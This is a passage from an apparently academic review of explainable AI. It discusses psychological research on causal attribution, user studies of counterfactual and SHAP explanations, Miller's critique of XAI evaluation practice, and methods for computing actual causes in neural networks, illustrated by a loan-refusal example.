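People seemed to reason badly by the model's standards in early tests, partly because the tests were flawed. In 1972 Leslie McArthur gave participants an event and one fact of each of the three kinds. Three factors with two values each make eight combinations, but participants had information about only four. Hilton points out that nobody could do an analysis of variance with half the data missing. McArthur's answer sheet also listed the person, the stimulus and the circumstances as possible causes, but participants had to write in any combination of causes themselves. Only 35% of their answers were combinations. When the psychologist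 Jos Jaspars listed all the combinations of causes in 1983, 61% were.

Alicke and colleagues also think that psychologists exaggerated how far people neglect consensus information. Later studies found that people could make the distinctions in Kelley's model. The more serious objections are that people often want something other than covariation, and that the model conflates two questions that people can distinguish.

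Hilton shows the second problem with an example in which Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone he knows, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. In experiments that listed all the possible answers, participants given this pattern mostly said that something about the occasion caused Paul to help. Yet we would call Paul a helpful person, because he helps almost everyone else. Hilton calls the judgement about the occasion causal explanation and the judgement about Paul dispositional attribution. They correspond fairly closely to claims about actual causation and claims about what generally happens.

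When Hilton asked participants only about dispositions, their answers followed the general pattern of behaviour, as he had predicted. But people do not completely separate the general question from the particular one. Dawn Iacobucci and Ann McGill reanalysed earlier experiments and found that explanations of single events were also partly influenced by the patterns people use to judge dispositions, as we would expect if some participants had answered the general question when asked the particular one.

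Ahn and colleagues (1995), in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, gave participants an event, such as a traffic accident, and asked what information would help establish its cause. Participants mostly wanted information about mechanisms, the processes that might have led to the event. They were more likely to ask whether the driver was drunk than whether other drivers had had accidents on the same road.

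This result is some of the best evidence that people care about the difference between the two banks. The equivalent question for Alice is whether the bank ever looked at her credit, and only information about the bank's procedure can answer it. However, people can ask whether the driver was drunk because they already know how drinking causes traffic accidents. It is less clear what a lay user would ask about a machine-learning model.

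### From the prediction to the world

In most experiments on AI explanations, researchers choose an explanation, show it to people, and measure what they do with it, rather than starting from what people expect.

Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second heard that an AI system had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Some factors could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others were probably irrelevant, like the plant, or more likely to be effects of a high salary than causes, like renting a penthouse.

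For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more. These ratings can differ. A penthouse, for example, is good evidence of a high salary but a poor way to get one. The group that saw explanations gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, but it did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors than the group that saw only the system's prediction did. The explanations therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what causes higher pay, not just about what goes with it.

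Tešić and Hahn describe the effect as relatively small, and ratings for the plant remained low. Recommendations to get a degree or change sector did not differ significantly between the groups, probably because most people already believed that both affect pay.

A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but warned half of each group that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause one. Warned participants who received explanations were also told that the explanations described such correlations. Explanations again led to stronger recommendations among people who weren't warned, but with the warning the recommendations were weaker and no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. So a short note can correct much of the mistake, at least for a few minutes and on a familiar subject. With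 about 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small remaining effect.

The participants applied an explanation of the system's output to the world. This mistake resembles advising a loan applicant to rent a safety deposit box, as in Beckers's example. But the warning is also slightly misleading, because owning a plant does make a causal difference to the output if the system would have changed its prediction. It would be more accurate to warn that the change would have altered the prediction but might not alter Tom's salary.

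### "Because" and "if"

Warren and colleagues compared causal and counterfactual explanations. They told 127 people about an app called SafeLimit that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, time spent drinking, and whether their stomach is full. Participants first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. One group also read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A second group read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4, and a third read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without help.

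| Group | People | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group made significantly more correct predictions than the group without explanations. The causal group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The groups differed much more in their opinions of the explanations than in their accuracy. The counterfactual group was clearly more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group, and trusted the app more.

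Warren and colleagues chose only cases in which changing a single feature would reverse the app's decision, and both explanations named that feature. Every such feature passes the but-for test, so it is an actual cause by Halpern's definition. The two groups read about the same cause in different words, so the results are not evidence that lay users do not want causes. The study did not test how people react when the counterfactual and the actual cause differ, as they do for Alice.

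The causal explanation also told people little, since they could already see that John had drunk 4 units. The counterfactual added that 3 would have been acceptable. Byrne and a colleague reduced this advantage in later experiments by leaving numbers out of the explanations. For example, people were told that a woman was under the limit "because she drank few units of alcohol", or that she would have been over it if she had drunk more. In the first of these experiments, 177 people still rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful, so the extra number can't be the whole reason for the preference. The counterfactuals didn't help them predict the app's decisions any better, however.

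Of the 173 people in the next experiment, 85 imagined that the details were theirs and decided whether they would drive, and the other 88 decided whether they would handle a chemical. Those who had read counterfactual explanations agreed with the app slightly more often, but only when its verdict was favourable. When it was unfavourable, people did better after reading causal explanations. If this carried over to lending, a refused applicant might learn more from a causal explanation than from a counterfactual one, but the difference was small and the experiment was not about loans.

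The researchers could compare a familiar subject, alcohol, with an unfamiliar one, chemical safety. In the first experiment, people predicted 66% of the alcohol decisions correctly but only 56% of the chemical ones, when guessing would have given 50%. In two further experiments, with 370 people in all, the researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less would put someone over the limit. Participants rated these false explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about alcohol to notice that something was wrong. Many loan applicants know as little about credit models as these participants knew about chemical safety, so an applicant's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it is correct.

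### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Attribution scores can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the borrower's risk of default. Colours showed the SHAP score of each feature, red for features that raised the predicted risk and blue for those that lowered it. Forty people took part with a researcher present, and another 107 did so alone online.

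The participants repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. The online group gave an average rating of 4.33 after seeing only the predictions and 4.75 after seeing the SHAP scores as well. Their ratings changed little after they wrote down how they thought the model worked and took a test, but the average fell to 3.64 when they saw their test results. In the supervised group, which started with the SHAP scores, the average fell from 4.60 to 3.73 over the session, and part of the drop came as soon as they had to put their understanding into words. Out of eight test questions, the online group answered an average of 2.66 correctly and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

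So people learned something from the scores, but less than they thought. SHAP can't account for the whole illusion, because the online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any scores. No group took the test without seeing SHAP, so we can't tell how much of the later fall in ratings was disappointment at a bad result. Participants also had to say how the model would treat other applicants, although each set of scores described only one. The results show that people struggle to work out a model's general behaviour from single cases, but the test did not cover what had caused any particular prediction.

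Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, examined which unsupported conclusions people draw from explanations. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the risk of disease. Participants judged statements about each one as true, false or impossible to infer. One was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. People could learn from it that glucose was the most important factor, but not that a higher body mass index would increase the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

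| Explanation | Correct about what it contained |
|---|---|
| Map of how two features affect the prediction | 85% |
| Overall importance of features | 68% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% |
| The model itself (equation or decision tree) | 50% |

People did much worse at recognising what they could not infer. They did best with counterfactual explanations, but even then only 39% answered correctly. Many of the rest wrongly thought the explanation showed how important its features were. The charts and maps were easier to understand than counterfactual explanations, but more likely to mislead. People who drew an unsupported conclusion were, on average, more confident than those who realised they could not draw one.

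The mistake with the bar chart was to infer how a feature affects individual predictions from a general statement about the model. Chromik and colleagues' participants had to do the opposite and build a general picture from individual scores. People evidently try to make both inferences and find neither easy.

Letting users explore for themselves does not necessarily help. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model used five features labelled A to E. All could request as many counterfactual explanations as they liked. One group could choose which features the explanations should change, the computer varied the choice at random for a second group, and the settings stayed fixed for a third. The groups did not differ in how well they understood the model or how satisfied they were.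 Those with the most control reported the most mental effort and frustration, and those with fixed settings were the most likely to think they understood the algorithm.

These students all had technical majors and nearly half studied computer science, so they were not typical lay users. But if people like them gain nothing from extra control, there is little reason to expect that a refused loan applicant would. Other forms of interaction may work better. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suffian and colleagues in which people understood a system better when they could give feedback on its counterfactual explanations.

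### Do lay users want the actual cause?

There is good evidence that people who ask why something happened want an explanation of that event, not a description of what usually happens. In the experiments about Paul and Linda, participants could attribute one act of help to something other than Paul's general character. Participants in Ahn and colleagues' experiments wanted to know what had led to a particular accident. Some evidence about AI also supports this view. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Brian Lim and colleagues that compared explanations answering "Why?", "Why not?", "How to?" and "What if?" for a decision tree. Users understood the system best with answers to "Why?", although this does not show that they would have asked that question.

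It is much less certain that people want an explanation to leave out a fact like Alice's bad credit, which would have led to a refusal if the bank had looked at it. The painkiller experiment suggests that they might not care whether it is left out. Alice would still have been refused if she had been a man with the same credit, just as the runner would still have been tired with the other painkiller, so people may think that her gender mattered less.

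*Crediting Causality* (Spellman, 1997) provides evidence on the other side. Spellman hypothesised that people credit each event in a sequence according to how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Suppose two people each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. After the first toss, the chance of winning is still 1/2. A matching second toss raises it to 1, so that toss should get all the credit. College students' judgements fitted the hypothesis in four experiments.

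SHAP uses the same kind of step, but averages over every possible order, so it would give the two tosses equal scores. A person who followed the actual order of events at the Old Boys' Club Bank would not give Alice's gender and credit equal shares. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the chance of refusal starts at 3/4. It rises to 1 as soon as the bank registers that she is a woman, and her credit cannot raise it any further:

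| | Old Boys' Club Bank | Mirror bank |
|---|---|---|
| Considered first | gender: 3/4 → 1 | credit: 3/4 → 1 |
| Credit for the refusal, following the order | gender 1/4, credit 0 | gender 0, credit 1/4 |
| SHAP | 1/8 each | 1/8 each |

If people judge the two banks this way, they will agree with Halpern's definition about both. But Spellman's students judged sequences of events, not the steps of a computer program. The order in which people learned about events also influenced their judgements, so Alice's answer might depend on which fact the bank told her first.

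The experiments with AI explanations do not settle what people expect when they ask why, because they measured reactions to explanations the researchers had chosen. Tešić and Hahn's participants drew conclusions about what raises salaries, and Xuan and colleagues' participants drew conclusions about how features affect predictions. Neither result shows that people had wanted to know about causes beforehand, and none of the systems had refused the participants something they needed. A more direct test would be to describe one of the two banks to each participant, offer several true statements about Alice's refusal, and ask which of them answers her question. The statements could include her SHAP scores, the fact that a man with good credit would have got the loan, and whether the bank checked her credit.

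Lenders have a reason to be careful whatever the result. If people tend to draw causal conclusions from any explanation they receive, many applicants who see equal scores for gender and credit will conclude that both caused the refusal. At the Old Boys' Club Bank, Alice might then spend years improving her credit record because she thinks it was a reason for the refusal.

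## Miller's charge that researchers build explanations for themselves

A developer who saw Alice's two equal SHAP scores would probably know that they only measure a difference from the average prediction. Alice probably wouldn't, and developers who use such scores every day can easily forget that other people don't know this. Alan Cooper described a similar problem in *The Inmates are Running the Asylum*. He argued that so much software is badly designed for its users because programmers make the design decisions instead of interaction designers, and end up designing for themselves.

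In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) applied Cooper's argument to XAI. They wrote that most AI researchers, themselves included, were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. If the experts who understand a model best also decide what counts as a good explanation of it, the explanation often won't be useful to other people. Miller and his co-authors wanted researchers to build on what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, and to test their explanations on people.

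### A survey of one reading list

Miller and colleagues took their evidence from the reading list of a 2017 workshop on XAI. The organisers had asked people to send in related papers, so the list reflected what researchers in the field considered relevant. Miller and colleagues had not contributed to it. They left out one of the 23 articles, a review of psychological research on explanation, and judged five others to be off topic, which left 17.

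Miller and colleagues scored each paper on its use of social science. A paper got 1 if it cited experimental research on how people explain things, 2 if it also based its algorithm on such research, and 0 otherwise. Eleven papers scored 0, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The remaining paper cited an article that they could not find, so they left its score open. They also checked whether each paper used human studies to evaluate its explanations. Three of the 17 papers were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Of the other 14, four used human studies.

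The survey is very little evidence for a claim about a whole field, and Miller and colleagues call it "merely illustrative". Even if the 14 papers had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with human studies would run from about 8% to 58%.

A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were building explanations for themselves. The paper that introduced LIME scored 0 for social science, although it reported a series of experiments with people and developed its own account of how people judge explanations. Miller and colleagues praise this work, but write that many researchers will not always need or be able to do the same, and that social science is then a sound place to start. The survey also didn't record whom each paper was for. Engineers who build a debugging tool for other engineers may have no reason to cite psychology. So the survey is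 reasonable evidence that XAI researchers made little use of the social sciences in 2017, and weaker evidence that they were building explanations for themselves.

### How far the charge is about causes

Miller's longer survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the charge and draws on more than 250 publications to review the research he thinks his colleagues are missing. It concentrates on what he calls everyday explanations, which tell someone why a particular fact occurred, and mostly leaves aside explanations of general relationships. He chose this focus because he thinks users lose trust in a system when they cannot understand particular things it did. He recommends Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause to AI researchers. He also warns that a statistical generalisation is an unsatisfying explanation of an event unless the generalisation is itself causally explained.

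The 2017 paper adds that researchers should not base XAI on Kelley's covariation model, because psychologists no longer accept it as an account of how people explain things. All these points favour explaining a decision by its actual causes, and would count against telling Alice only that the bank usually refuses applicants with bad credit.

But most of the survey is about what to do once the causes are known. Only one of its four main findings favours causes as such, the finding that citing causes works better than citing statistics. The others are that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, that they expect to hear one or two causes rather than all of them, and that explaining is a social activity in which the speaker takes account of what the listener believes. Miller insists that showing someone a chain of causes is not yet an explanation. He writes that finding the causes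 is often the easiest part of the problem, because they are accessible in the underlying model.

This is true of the Old Boys' Club Bank for anyone who has its three equations, but not of LIME or SHAP when they use only inputs and outputs. Miller was right that many researchers neglected the listener, but he seems to have underestimated how often their methods also fail to identify the cause.

Some of his advice even leads away from actual causes. Miller and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people disproportionately preferred simple explanations over more probable ones. They suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful when the main aim is to establish trust. In the longer survey, Miller goes further and says that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if we want people to act in some positive way. By that standard,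 the Old Boys' Club Bank could tell Alice that it refused her because of her bad credit, which she would probably believe. Miller does point out that an explainer who wants trust has a different goal from a listener who wants to understand a decision.

Miller's charge is therefore mainly about users in general. A lender could follow nearly all of his advice, giving short explanations tested on hundreds of applicants, and still give Alice the wrong cause.

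### Adding a foil to an actual cause

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) combines the two concerns in a formal definition by adding a foil to Halpern's definition of actual causation. He relies on the philosopher Peter Lipton's idea that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to name something that helped cause P and that has no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's not happening.

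Miller's example is a program that identifies small creatures from five features:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program also recognises spiders and beetles, and outputs "unknown" for any combination of features that fits none of the four. If it labels an image "bee", all five features are actual causes of the label, because changing any of them would have changed the output. But if someone asks why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly", the answer is the stinger and the four wings, not the six legs, which a fly also has.

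In simplified form, a contrastive cause consists of one or more variables, each with its actual value and an alternative value, such that

- the actual values are a cause of what happened, or part of one;
- the foil did not happen;
- the alternative values would be a cause of the foil, or part of one, in some situation that the model allows;
- the two values of each variable differ;
- no larger set of variables meets these conditions.

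Miller gives a similar definition for questions about two real cases, such as why the bank refused Alice but lent to somebody else. He thinks XAI researchers have neglected these questions, although some intensive care doctors have asked to be shown similar patients with different diagnoses.

The definition gives a better answer about Alice than a plain comparison with a successful applicant, which would list both her gender and her credit, because Miller's first condition removes any difference that was not a cause of the refusal. At the Old Boys' Club Bank, only her gender remains, so the explanation is that the bank refused her rather than lending to her because she is a woman and not a man. At the mirror bank, only her credit remains. The foil narrows down the actual causes but can't replace them, because without the first condition the two banks would again get the same explanation.

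Alice's case is also a counterexample to Miller's theorem that changing all the contrastive causes to their alternative values would bring about the foil. The theorem works for the bee, which would become a fly if we took away its stinger and two of its wings. But if we change Alice's gender to male, the Old Boys' Club Bank checks her credit and refuses her anyway. The proof assumes that anything else that would have to change must also be a contrastive cause. Alice's credit would have to change, but it was not a cause of her refusal. The theorem therefore needs an exception for preemption. In such cases, people can learn from a correct contrastive explanation why they were unsuccessful without learning how to succeed.

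### Supporting the user's own hypotheses

Miller later became critical of contrastive explanations as well, objecting in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that they are a form of persuasion. The system recommends one option and gives reasons for it and against the others, but none against its own recommendation. He compares this to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against that option and any other you raise.

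Miller wants decision-support tools to be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The tool highlights three likely diagnoses without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence in favour. It lists the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against.

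This proposal is for operators, such as doctors, and it changes what needs explaining. The doctor wants to know what caused this patient's symptoms, which is a question about actual causation in the world, not about the system's output. Alice, by contrast, has no decision to make, because the bank has already decided on her application. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that an accountable person has time to consider, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made on a large scale.

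Miller reports that when he described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence that Prudence would help them more. Miller himself cites experiments on designs that make people think before they accept a recommendation, for instance by asking for their own decision first. These designs slightly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, but participants liked them least.

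Direct tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a tool that shows how strongly the evidence supports or counts against a hypothesis. People made more accurate decisions with it, and relied on the system less, than with recommendations or with explanations alone. However, they were slightly more likely to rely on it too little than people who got recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which the approach did not improve decisions and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. Miller had warned of this risk, because people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence.

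### Later counts of user testing

Miller's work influenced the explanations researchers built more than how they tested them. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) suggest that his longer survey may have convinced XAI researchers that counterfactual explanations were important. They examined 117 papers on the subject, which together proposed 100 methods. Only 36 (31%) included a user study, and 25 (21%) tested a specific method on people. Seven compared one method with another. The share of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew.

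Keane and colleagues also give an example of researchers' intuitions being wrong. Researchers generally assume that a good counterfactual explanation changes few features, and some methods aim for only one or two. When a group at the University of Ulm varied the number, people rated explanations that changed two or three features much more highly than those that changed one. This supports Miller's charge more directly than a count of papers does, because here the experts' idea of a good explanation differed from the users'.

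Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower figure. They searched a large database for papers with terms like "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, and found 18,254. Narrowing the search to papers that also mentioned some kind of testing with people left 253. They read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had evaluated an explanation with people. That is 54% of the 237, but only 0.7% of the 18,254.

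The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, but counted them all as having no human evaluation. Their narrower search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" followed closely by one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", probably the most common name for such an experiment. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counts 220 papers with XAI user studies up to July 2022, well above 128. Suh and colleagues anticipate the objection, replying that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

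They also misreport the 2017 survey. They write that none of its 23 papers included empirical testing, but five did, counting one that Miller and colleagues judged off topic. Of the 253 papers in their own search, 11 cited the 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues, and six of those had a human evaluation. The proportion was about the same among the other papers, so researchers who cited the charge were apparently no more likely to act on it.

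In *Position*, a paper calling for better user studies, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies. This is almost five times the number that Suh and colleagues found, but Suh and colleagues started from XAI papers in general and asked how many test explanations on people, while Pičulin and colleagues started from papers that do so and asked how well they do it. Pičulin and colleagues did not count the papers without a user study, so we can't work out from their figure of 607 what share of XAI papers include one.

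The most recent count comes from *Position*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that XAI researchers should define what they are trying to achieve before they invent more methods. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from six machine-learning conferences. By its classification, 77% proposed a new method and 56% tested whether explanations were faithful to the model, but only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but that sample is too small to tell us much about any single figure. They also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

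| Count | Papers examined | With human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a workshop reading list | 4 (29%) |
| Keane and colleagues | 117 on counterfactual explanation | 36 (31%) |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 found by keyword | 128 (0.7%) |
| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 chosen because they have user studies | all |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine-learning conferences | 11% |

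The percentages differ because the groups counted different things, but every group that calculated a percentage found that most papers had no human evaluation. The number of user studies has grown. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* lists one paper from 2017 and 84 from 2021.

These counts don't show whom the researchers were building for, but Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about this in a separate survey of 34 people who had used XAI methods, most of them academics. Respondents could choose more than one intended audience for a recent project. Of the 34, 21 chose machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 17 chose experts in other fields, and 10 chose non-experts. Fifteen said they had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, and only four had used a user study to check whether their explanations were correct. The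 sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. But the results support a milder version of Miller's charge, that researchers build most often for people like themselves and least often for lay users.

### Developers, user studies and proxy tests

It is acceptable to build explanations for developers, who need to find faults in their models. Suh and colleagues grant that some work, such as using XAI to make scientific discoveries, probably doesn't need broad testing on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise exempt research on the inner workings of models that aims only at scientific understanding. Miller and colleagues complained about explanations that fail their intended users, so their complaint doesn't apply when researchers are the intended users. It does apply when a lender sends Alice scores that engineers designed for debugging.

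More user studies would not help much if they were like many of the existing ones. Pičulin and colleagues found that most are hard to reproduce and do not represent the real users or situation. Most also lack a baseline or placebo explanation, so they can't show whether people benefited from the content of an explanation or just from receiving one. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as having a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some asked participants little more than whether they thought something was explainable, or compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

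Better studies can produce discouraging results. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes one with professional fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their normal work to participate. It reports that LIME, SHAP and a third method all failed to improve the analysts' decisions over the baseline. A study that only asked the analysts whether they liked the explanations could not have found this.

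Critics of XAI are also often vague about what would satisfy them. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, observes that dozens of position papers have tried to say what the field lacks, often without enough detail for researchers to know when they have fixed it. Miller's advice to build on social science has this weakness. Suh and colleagues chose not to use his scores for it, partly because they found it hard to tell which citations should count. The advice to test explanations on people is much clearer.

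Since such tests are slow and expensive, researchers often use a proxy, a measure that a computer can calculate without participants. Miller and colleagues consider proxies valid, especially for methods in early development, and never asked for a human experiment in every paper. Keane and colleagues object that hardly anyone has checked the usual proxies against people's judgements. Many methods, for example, score counterfactuals by how numerically close they are to the original case. By this measure, a house with 2.312 rooms is a very good counterfactual for a house with two, although it makes no sense to a buyer. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers first test whether a proxy predicts how well people do at a particular task, and then use it only for that task.

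Proxies matter even more for explanations that name an actual cause, because Alice's satisfaction with such an explanation is no evidence that it names the right cause. Researchers can test whether it does without participants. They can apply an explanation method to systems whose procedures they know, such as the two banks, and check whether it identifies gender as the cause at one and credit at the other. They would still need people like Alice to find out whether anyone understands the explanation.

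## Finding actual causes in trained models

The Old Boys' Club Bank decides with three equations, so we could test Alice's gender and credit by hand. With dozens of variables, a computer has to do the testing, and the work grows very quickly as variables are added.

In Halpern's definition, each variable can play one of three roles. We change it as part of the candidate cause, hold it at its actual value as a witness, or let it follow its own equation. With n variables, there are 3ⁿ ways to assign the roles. The bank example has four variables besides the loan, which gives 81 assignments. Twenty variables give about 3.5 billion, and 28 give about 23 trillion. If some variables have more than two values, as income does, the computer must also try different replacement values.

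To verify a cause, we have to show that some choice of witnesses makes the outcome change and that no smaller set of facts would do. We can check the right witnesses quickly once we have them, but finding them may mean trying almost all of the combinations. According to *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026), this puts the 2015 definition in a complexity class called D1P, which is easier than the class for the original definition. Computer scientists still do not expect any method to be fast on all models, so researchers try to rule out many combinations at once or settle for a sample.

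### Testing many witness sets at once

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) looks for every actual cause of a neural network's output when its inputs influence one another. In the paper's example, a bank's network estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high. The inputs are five yes/no features: high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, unsecured exposure and having a guarantor. A causal model describes how these features depend on each other. For example, high expenses without a high income can cause negative cash flow.

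One applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network puts the risk at 0.66. The search for causes goes like this:

1. Pick a candidate, starting with single features and moving on to pairs and larger sets, and switch it to the opposite value.
2. For every other feature, leave open whether it is a witness or follows its equation, and work out the range of values it could take.
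3. Pass these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower and an upper limit for the risk.
4. If the lower limit is at least 0.5, no choice of witnesses covered by the ranges changes the decision, so discard them all. If the upper limit is below 0.5, every choice changes it, and the candidate is a cause.
5. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.5, take one of the open features, make it a witness in one branch and let it follow its equation in the other, and repeat the calculation for both.

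The program skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, which enforces Halpern's third condition. The ranges it calculates can be wider than the true ones but never narrower. The program may therefore do some unnecessary splitting, but it won't miss a cause.

Switching high expenses to "no" gives a risk of 0.41, so the applicant's high expenses are a cause. For high income, the first range runs from 0.08 to 1.00, which is too wide to show whether it is a cause. After further splits on cash flow and expenses, all four remaining ranges are on the high-risk side, so the high income alone is not a cause. Negative cash flow is a cause, but only with unsecured exposure as a witness. Without the negative cash flow, this applicant would have had unsecured exposure, which would have kept the risk high. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, "no", the risk falls below 0.5.

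Strobel and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated causal models, each with a trained network attached. They did nine runs at each size and stopped any run that reached 180 seconds.

| Variables | Testing whole ranges | Trying every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | all finished, median 5.8 s | all finished, median 92.0 s |
| 22 | all finished, median 6.7 s | none finished |
| 28 | all finished, median 34.5 s | none finished |
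| 30 | two thirds finished | none finished |
| 34 | none finished | none finished |

Increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely changed the running time for models with ten variables. Running time depends instead on the number of variables in the causal model, and 28 is small compared with the more than 200 features in the hospital admission model that Mothilal and colleagues examined. Searching only for causes with up to eight features helps, and with that limit some runs still finished at 56 variables.

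Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, and almost 30% had at least fifteen. A program that reports only the first cause it finds would therefore often leave out others that are just as good. Another 18.3% had no cause, because no change could move the output by more than 0.3, the threshold for counting it as different.

Many of the causes also combined many features. Only 52 of 10,885 were single features, and about 40% consisted of nine or more. An applicant could do very little with a list of fifteen joint causes of nine features each. Random models may exaggerate this problem, since lenders don't design their procedures by drawing logical operations at random.

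### The food-assistance case

Strobel and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Each year, officials re-examine a small sample of households to check whether the original decision on benefits was correct. The researchers trained a network on government data to flag households whose decision was probably wrong, then asked why it had flagged each one.

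The network has 20 yes/no inputs. Ten are facts about the household, such as whether it has an elderly member. The other ten, such as whether it passes the asset test, follow from those facts under federal rules. The rules supply the causal model, so nobody has to guess it, although the model leaves out deductions and other special cases. The program found a median of 23 minimal causes per flagged household, in a median of 4.6 seconds. About a third of the causes were single features.

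When the researchers treated all 20 inputs as independent, the median rose to 50. They call 14.9% of these causes (167 of 1,118) spurious, because the change no longer reversed the network's decision once the other inputs adjusted to it. For example, if a household's only elderly or disabled member had not been elderly, the entry "has an elderly or disabled member" would have changed too.

However, "spurious" is too strong a word under Halpern's definition, which allows us to hold all the other inputs at their actual values. The network then receives the same inputs as in the independent case and changes its decision, so these sets meet the second condition. At worst, they contain facts that a smaller cause doesn't need. The 14.9% is better read as the share of explanations that would wrongly predict what would happen if the household's circumstances changed. It also comes from only 11 different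 household profiles and a weak network, which was right in about 62.8% of cases, compared with about 60.3% for always guessing the more common answer.

The causal model in both examples covers the network's inputs but not its internal workings. Suppose a network had learned the Old Boys' Club Bank's decisions from gender and credit, and neither input influenced the other. The method would identify gender and credit together as the only cause of Alice's refusal, as in the one-equation model. To distinguish this bank from the mirror bank, someone would have to add the credit check to the causal model.

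### Working backwards from the outcome

Woydt and colleagues' program first lists the combinations of values that would have given a different outcome, and works back through the equations to rule out those whose values could not occur together. It then tests a candidate cause by looking it up in the list.

For Alice, the different outcome is a loan. The Old Boys' Club Bank's third equation requires a male applicant and a "check-failed" value of "no". If we test gender with "check-failed" as the witness, we look for a combination on the list in which "check-failed" has its actual value, "no". One such combination has a male applicant, so her gender is a cause. If we test her credit instead, she remains a woman, and no combination on the list includes a woman. The program never has to try replacement values one at a time, which saves the most work when a variable has many possible values.

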